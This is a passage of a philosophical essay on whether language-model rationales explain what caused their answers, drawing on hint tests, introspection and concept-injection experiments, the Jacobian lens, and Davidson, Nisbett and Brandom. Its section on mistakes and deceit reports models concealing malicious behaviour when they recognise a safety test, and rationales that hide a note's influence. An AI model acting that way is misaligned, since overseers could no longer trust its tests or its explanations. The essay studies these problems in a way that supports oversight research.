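As Povich notes, a barometer reading reduces uncertainty about whether a storm will come, but not about what causes it. A rationale could likewise help an observer predict a model's answers without revealing what causes them.

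Suppose a model copies its answer from any note below the options. In a set of test questions like the hinted one, the note gives C as the answer whenever the patient's ferritin is normal and B whenever it is low. The model's rationale is that it chose C because the ferritin was normal. An observer who believes this will predict every answer correctly. If she had been guessing before, the rationale's normalized gain is 1, even though the rationale is wrong about the cause.

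To discover the error, a researcher would have to change the note but not the ferritin. The resulting question may look odd because it pairs a low ferritin with a note in favour of C, but it separates the two possible causes.

Taking related questions only from real data can rule out useful tests of an explanation. Mayne and colleagues reject an artificial employee with an executive position and a very low salary, because no such person occurs in the data. But if a model relied on salary and its explanation cited seniority, that employee would be a good test of the explanation. Pairs of real rows that differ in only one feature can separate some causes, but not those that always change together. Realistic questions are better for testing how well an explanation works in ordinary use, but finding out what caused an answer sometimes requires unrealistic ones.

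A true account of the causes can also fail to improve an observer's predictions. "The model wrote C because the note gave C as the answer" would be true of the model that copies notes, but it wouldn't help an observer who already expected this. A complete list of the model's activations wouldn't help a doctor, who couldn't interpret it. A true statement may make predictions worse if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from what it omits, as Bob did when he heard only about the drought. A gain of zero or less therefore doesn't show that a rationale is false.

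Even so, a rationale that improves an observer's predictions is useful. A doctor deciding when to check a model's work benefits from knowing what it will answer, even if she is wrong about why. But her predictions may fail when the notes and the blood tests disagree, and a researcher can find that out beforehand only by testing observers on such cases.

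## What the model's intent and self-knowledge still matter for

Step 4 of the argument sets the model's intent aside, but "intent" covers two questions. One is whether the model wrote the rationale to make its answer understood, which is roughly Achinstein's condition. The other is whether the model gave its answer for a reason and, if so, which one.

If an explanation is a body of information, a rationale can explain an output even if the model didn't intend it to, but any intent behind the output itself can still matter. Suppose a judge refuses a man bail and writes her reasons in a diary she wants nobody to read. She isn't explaining anything to anyone, but the diary may still be right about why she refused. If she refused because the man had insulted her, though, a correct account of the refusal must include that motive.

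### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), pointed out that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man is fond of his rich aunt and also hopes to inherit her money. He visits her in hospital. Either reason would make sense of the visit, but perhaps fondness alone would never have led him to go. In that case, "He went because he is fond of her" is false, even though he is fond of her and did go. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, so the reason for which the man went is the one that caused him to go.

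In the hinted question, the normal ferritin is a reason to answer C, and the model answered C, but it doesn't follow that the model answered C for that reason. If Davidson is right, experiments that look for the causes of an answer are also the right way to look for the model's reasons, supposing it has any.

A reason can also cause an outcome without being the reason the person acted. In a later example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused the man's fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. A chain of thought would be a little like this if it helped only through its length, as rows of dots can. The steps would be a cause of the answer, but their content would not be the reason for it.

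If answering is an action, we need to explain what the model was trying to do as well as why the letter C appeared. Imagine two models that both answer C because of the note. One is trying to find the right answer and treats the note as evidence, while the other is trying to agree with whoever wrote it. If the note had read "A first-year student guessed C", the first model would probably have ignored it and the second would not. "The model answered C because of the note" is true of both models, but it leaves out this difference in aim, which would matter to a hospital.

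One might object that a causal account of the output doesn't need to mention reasons. When a woman votes by raising her hand, a physiologist can trace the nerve impulses and muscle contractions without mentioning the vote. A researcher could likewise trace a model's computation from the question to the letter C, and this would leave nothing for a reason to cause.

This is correct about the letter. But we couldn't easily work out from even a complete physiological account whether the woman would have raised her hand for the other candidate, which is usually what people want to know. A defender of the objection can reply that we could work it out from a simpler causal model, with variables such as "how much the note counts", and that we needn't call these variables reasons. I think this reply succeeds. A researcher can find out whether the ferritin or the note made the difference without deciding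 whether a language model is an agent. If the model is an agent, though, its aims are among the causes she is looking for, so she can't ignore them as she can ignore its intentions towards the reader.

### A rationale that is right by luck

Suppose a model cites the ferritin whenever it answers a question like this one, whatever produced its answer, and that on one occasion the ferritin did produce the letter C. The rationale is then correct and, on Lewis's account, informative, but a reader doesn't yet have good reason to rely on it.

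*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) distinguishes between accurate and grounded self-descriptions. A model's description of its internal state is *accurate* if it is true, and *grounded* if it causally depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. For example, a model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate but not grounded if the model says so only because its developers trained it to.

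Some invented figures show why grounding matters to a reader. In 100 questions, the ferritin decides the answer 60 times and a note decides it 40 times. A model that always cites the ferritin is right 60 times, but reading its rationale leaves the probability that the ferritin was decisive at 60%, where it was before. Another model cites the ferritin in 57 of the 60 cases where it was decisive and in 4 of the 40 where it wasn't. When this model cites the ferritin, the probability is

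57 / (57 + 4) ≈ 93%.

A reader could also be entitled to believe an ungrounded rationale if she knew from other studies that the ferritin nearly always determines such answers. But she would then be relying on those studies and would not need the rationale.

### Injected thoughts

Experiments on introspection test whether models' reports about themselves are ever grounded. Lindsey put a known state into a model and checked whether its reports changed. For example, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get an activation pattern for text in capitals. He then told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern on only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

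In the capitals example, the model reported an injected thought that seemed to relate to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injection. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at a suitable layer and strength. He stresses that the models usually fail. Even in the successful trials, he could verify only the detection and the name of the concept. He suspects that the model made up other details, such as its description of the capitals pattern as "overly intense".

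In another experiment that bears on intent, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point in the text, the model answered that the word was intended.

This is evidence that the model's claims about what it meant to write depend on its earlier activations and not only on the text, a possibility missing from Sarkar's argument. But the same experiment shows how such claims can be false. The model had not chosen the word in either case, and the injected activations only led it to claim that it had.

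The test conditions are also unlike ordinary use. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model is told that a researcher will inject a thought on half of the trials and is asked whether it detects one. A doctor wants to know whether the note or the ferritin led to C, and a model might detect a foreign pattern in its activations without being able to tell her that.

A model's answers may also reveal less than its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters injected a concept earlier in the conversation, stopped, and then asked the model whether they had injected one. Its most likely reply was "no" whether or not they had, but the injection shifted the probabilities. From these probabilities, the experimenters could recover up to 1.66 of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits needed to identify which of nine concepts they had used. Different prompts greatly improved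 the model's reports. So a false denial in a rationale doesn't prove that the model lacked the relevant information. But traces of a concept could also make a model more likely to name it without the model registering anything about its own state, as a person may say "tide" more readily after hearing about the moon.

### Doubts about these experiments

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the case for introspection is premature. They set two conditions for introspection. The model must have *privileged access*, meaning that its report depends on something in its internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. The report must also come from a *second-order* representation, one about the model's own representations.

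Singh and colleagues first examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' activations. In one, the researchers sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" into two groups by where the model's activations fell along a certain direction. They showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but this doesn't show that it read its own activations. The direction came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing, so the model could have labelled the sentences by their meaning. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, which gave a direction unrelated to wrongdoing, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

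A second experiment asked models to predict how strongly they held to a learned fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt falsely claimed that the capital is Rome. With three levels to choose from, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later processing, was right 50% to 57% of the time. A rationale about ferritin is open to the same doubt, because a model could write it from the question alone.

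Injection experiments don't have this problem, because the researcher's intervention isn't in the input. But Singh and colleagues suspect that models only detect that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported real injections and rarely reported one on normal trials, much as Claude had. But they also reported injections when only the prompt was unusual. When Singh and colleagues gave them a separate option for interference through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection.

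Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders can't access their activations. Their results show that a model could pass the original test by detecting only that something was unusual, but not that Claude did so. Claude also named many of the concepts, which detecting something unusual doesn't explain. But Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

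A rationale could presumably be trustworthy without meeting Singh and colleagues' second condition, second-order representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold. The rule represents nothing about itself, so it doesn't introspect in their sense, but a researcher could rely on its reports as an engineer relies on a boiler's log. Privileged access matters more, because without it we learn from the rationale only what anyone could have inferred from the question.

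They also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that deals with this better. The researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for the options' features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from the question. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves, not monitoring what they were doing at the time.

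Stored knowledge is often enough to explain a decision correctly. A clerk who remembers the rule for approving loans can usually give the right reason for an approval, but if he approves a loan because the applicant is his cousin, he may still cite the rule. Similarly, a model that knows how it generally weighs blood tests could cite them even when a note, rather than the tests, decided its answer. Mayne and colleagues attribute the modest advantage of models' own explanations over those from other models partly to privileged access, but it could also come from this kind of general knowledge.

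### Training models to describe themselves

Even if models rarely report their own workings well, they may be able to learn to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out what affected models' answers and used the results as training examples. In one task, which closely resembles the hinted question, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and compared the model's answers with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

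The model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. To test whether self-knowledge helped, Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of the same size, to answer the same questions about Qwen.

| Model describing Qwen3-8B | Entirely correct about the effect of a hint | Entirely correct about the effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
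| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, though it did in about half. When the answer changed, untrained Qwen correctly gave the new answer 10.3% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that models seldom mention hints, and suggests that the failure isn't inevitable. A model that had learned this task could add "Without the note, I would have answered B" to its rationale for the hinted question.

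Qwen had an obvious advantage over Llama, however. It could get its own no-hint answer by working on the question without the hint, while Llama had to predict another model's answer. So Qwen could do well by predicting *what* it would answer, even if it had no access to *how* it reached the original answer. Li and colleagues note that the task resembles earlier work in this respect, which tested whether models can predict their own outputs.

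The task about activations is harder to dismiss. The researchers ran a model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and asked the trained copy how this would change the output. Qwen again did better than Llama, though by a smaller margin. In a third task, models described what kinds of input activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier version, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, so the advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

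In all three tasks, training changed the copy that gives the descriptions but not the model it describes, so the copy is describing the model it used to be. The copies also learned to reproduce the results of particular tests, and it is uncertain whether a model that can describe the effect of a one-line hint could detect subtler influences. Li and colleagues recommend checking such descriptions against experiments whenever a lot is at stake.

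### What a model could put into words

Part of the difficulty may be that much of a model's computation is in a form it can't report. People have the same limitation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe her plan to go shopping but has no access to the process by which her brain adjusts her posture and breathing. In the paper behind that post, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

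Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ when the model processes token t. The researchers calculate how a small change in h(ℓ, t) would affect the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one, t′, and average over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Multiplying a set of activations by J(ℓ), then converting the result to word scores as the model's last step does, gives a list of words that those activations generally dispose the model to use, now or later. Because J(ℓ) is an average, it picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words in many situations, not only those it happens to use in one.

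Only a small part of the activations is of this kind, less than 10% of the variation in any layer according to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. But the model seems to use this part for deliberate reasoning. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, first 9 and then 7 appeared among these concepts. When the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French and that the country's old currency was the franc. But it went on writing in Spanish, so the automatic process that continues the text evidently didn't depend on the concept the model used to answer questions about the text.

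This can help distinguish two reasons the model might not mention the note in the hinted question. If the lens showed the note among the reportable concepts just before the model wrote C, and swapping that concept out changed the answer, then the model could have mentioned the note. If the note affected the answer only through the rest of the activations, the model may have been unable to report it.

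The lens has limits, some of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The basic version finds only single-token concepts, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also lists concepts without showing what role they play. "Iron" would presumably appear whenever a model was considering anaemia, whether or not iron determined the answer, so researchers still need swaps to find the causes.

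Dehaene and colleagues, whose theory of human consciousness inspired the research, call it a landmark but still want clearer evidence that concepts enter this part of the activations in an all-or-nothing way, as they believe happens in the brain. That doubt concerns consciousness more than rationales. They also remark that a model's access to its own processing seems limited, which is more relevant here, and give the example of the mismatch between how Claude adds numbers and how it describes adding them. Their commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights.

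### How well people know their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour either. In their best-known experiment, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited things like quality. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour largely by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

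Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many of the experiments behind this conclusion were unfair tests. The experimenters found a cause by comparing groups in different conditions, but each participant saw only one condition and couldn't make that comparison. A shopper who sees the stockings in one arrangement can't know what she would have chosen in another. The same objection applies to hint tests, since the model sees the question only with the note.

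The complaint is a fair defence of the shopper, but it doesn't make her explanation right. It also doesn't apply to everything people report. Dehaene and colleagues, citing the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, say that people can genuinely introspect, though mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone doing long division aloud, for example, can usually report the steps. This suggests that a chain of thought on a hard problem may be a better report than an explanation of a quick choice, in both models and people.

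Barez and colleagues give three reasons why it is fair to demand faithful rationales from models, even though the reasons people give are often wrong too. First, in important matters we can check people's accounts against direct evidence such as official documents, but researchers often use chains of thought without any such check. Second, training can weaken the link between a model's rationale and its computation, whereas nobody normally trains people to separate what they think from what they say. Third, researchers can inspect a model's activations without the moral objection that applies to inspecting people's thoughts at will.

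The point about training is the strongest, although people also learn to give respectable reasons, for example in job interviews. The point about documents is a reason to check rationales, and it would still apply if models were exactly as reliable as people. The point about activations shows only that a stricter standard is possible. We need one when someone uses the rationale to predict what the model will do in other cases.

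### Mistakes and deceit

A false rationale may be a mistake or a deception. To deceive a reader, a model would have to write the rationale in order to give her a false belief, so anyone who thinks models have no intentions must think they never deceive in this sense. Intent doesn't determine whether the rationale is accurate. Sincere speakers can be wrong, as the shoppers were. A model trying to deceive might also tell the truth by accident, if it wrongly concluded that the note had no effect and then cited the note to hide what it took to be the real reason. It could also mislead with accurate statements by mentioning the ferritin, which did play a part, and omitting the note.

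A researcher can therefore ignore the model's intent when she checks a single rationale against the computation, but not when she draws conclusions about other rationales. Suppose a model has mentioned the note in 95 of 100 tests in which the note changed its answer. If its failures are mistakes, she can expect it to do about as well on similar questions in a hospital. But if it mentions notes only when it recognises a test, she can learn almost nothing from the 95% about what it will do in the hospital.

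Even an honest model may do worse on unfamiliar questions than it did in testing. But deception, unlike mistakes, tends to occur where nobody is looking. More tests of the same kind would help with mistakes, while detecting deceit would require tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence from inside the model.

Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence of that sort. During safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared among Claude's reportable concepts, though the model didn't necessarily write them. When the researchers removed these concepts, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. In another model, which developers had deliberately made prone to writing harmful code, the lens revealed "secretly" and "trick". These results show that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour, which is enough to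 make the worry about the 95% practical, though they don't prove that a model intends to deceive in the way a person does.

However, a false rationale can be a mistake rather than a lie. In Mayne and colleagues' results, for instance, the errors seemed to come more from trouble describing relevant features than from hiding sensitive ones. Better self-knowledge would reduce such mistakes, but it could also make deception easier. Lindsey warns of this, as do Li and colleagues, because a model that knows more about its own workings has more to conceal and may be better at recognising when someone is testing it.

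### Answering for one's reasons

People do more with reasons than pass on information. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, someone who asserts something takes on a *commitment* to it. Others may draw out its consequences, challenge it, and ask what *entitles* her to it. If it conflicts with something else she holds, she has to defend it or withdraw one of the two. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses this account to ask whether language models really give reasons.

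Muhammad tried it on a single conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. The model first argued against banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, partly because they give lonely people "genuine comfort". He then stipulated that long-term studies had shown these companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model agreed that this contradicted its earlier claim and that a ban would be easier to defend if the data showed severe harm. But it never stated that the earlier claim was false, and Muhammad concludes that the model described how one should revise a view without revising its own.

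This seems a little harsh. The studies were imaginary, a careful person might also have answered with "if", and one short conversation can't show much about models in general. A better reason to doubt that models answer for what they write is that a withdrawal usually has no effect beyond the conversation. A doctor who admits she misread a ferritin result is expected to read the next one differently, and her colleagues will hold her to it. A model may apologise for following the note and then follow the same note when the next user asks.

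Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, emphasises that speakers are accountable to particular people. If a friend tells you that a film starts at eight and it doesn't, she owes *you* an apology or an excuse. Löhr imagines a digital assistant that gives a user in Amsterdam the starting time in Hong Kong. The user wants to hold someone to account, but the assistant doesn't seem capable of being accountable, and nobody else made the statement.

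Some philosophers reply that the chatbot's owners are responsible for what it writes, as if it spoke on their behalf. Löhr thinks this doesn't fit how people talk with chatbots, since they treat the chatbot itself as having made the claim. He concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak, and he prefers the first option. But calling the chatbot responsible wouldn't enable it to compensate the user or give it anything to lose by being wrong again. The user still needs a person or a company for that.

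The difference matters most when someone uses reasons to justify a decision to the person it affects. Suppose a hospital stops a patient's iron tablets because a model answered C, and when she asks why, the hospital gives her the model's three steps. If the note turns out to have produced the answer, the steps may still be medically sound, but nobody based the decision on them. If a doctor had signed the steps, she would have to explain why she presented them as the grounds for the decision, and the patient could complain about her if she had no good explanation. With only the model's text, the patient has no one to ask for that explanation, even if the text is accurate.
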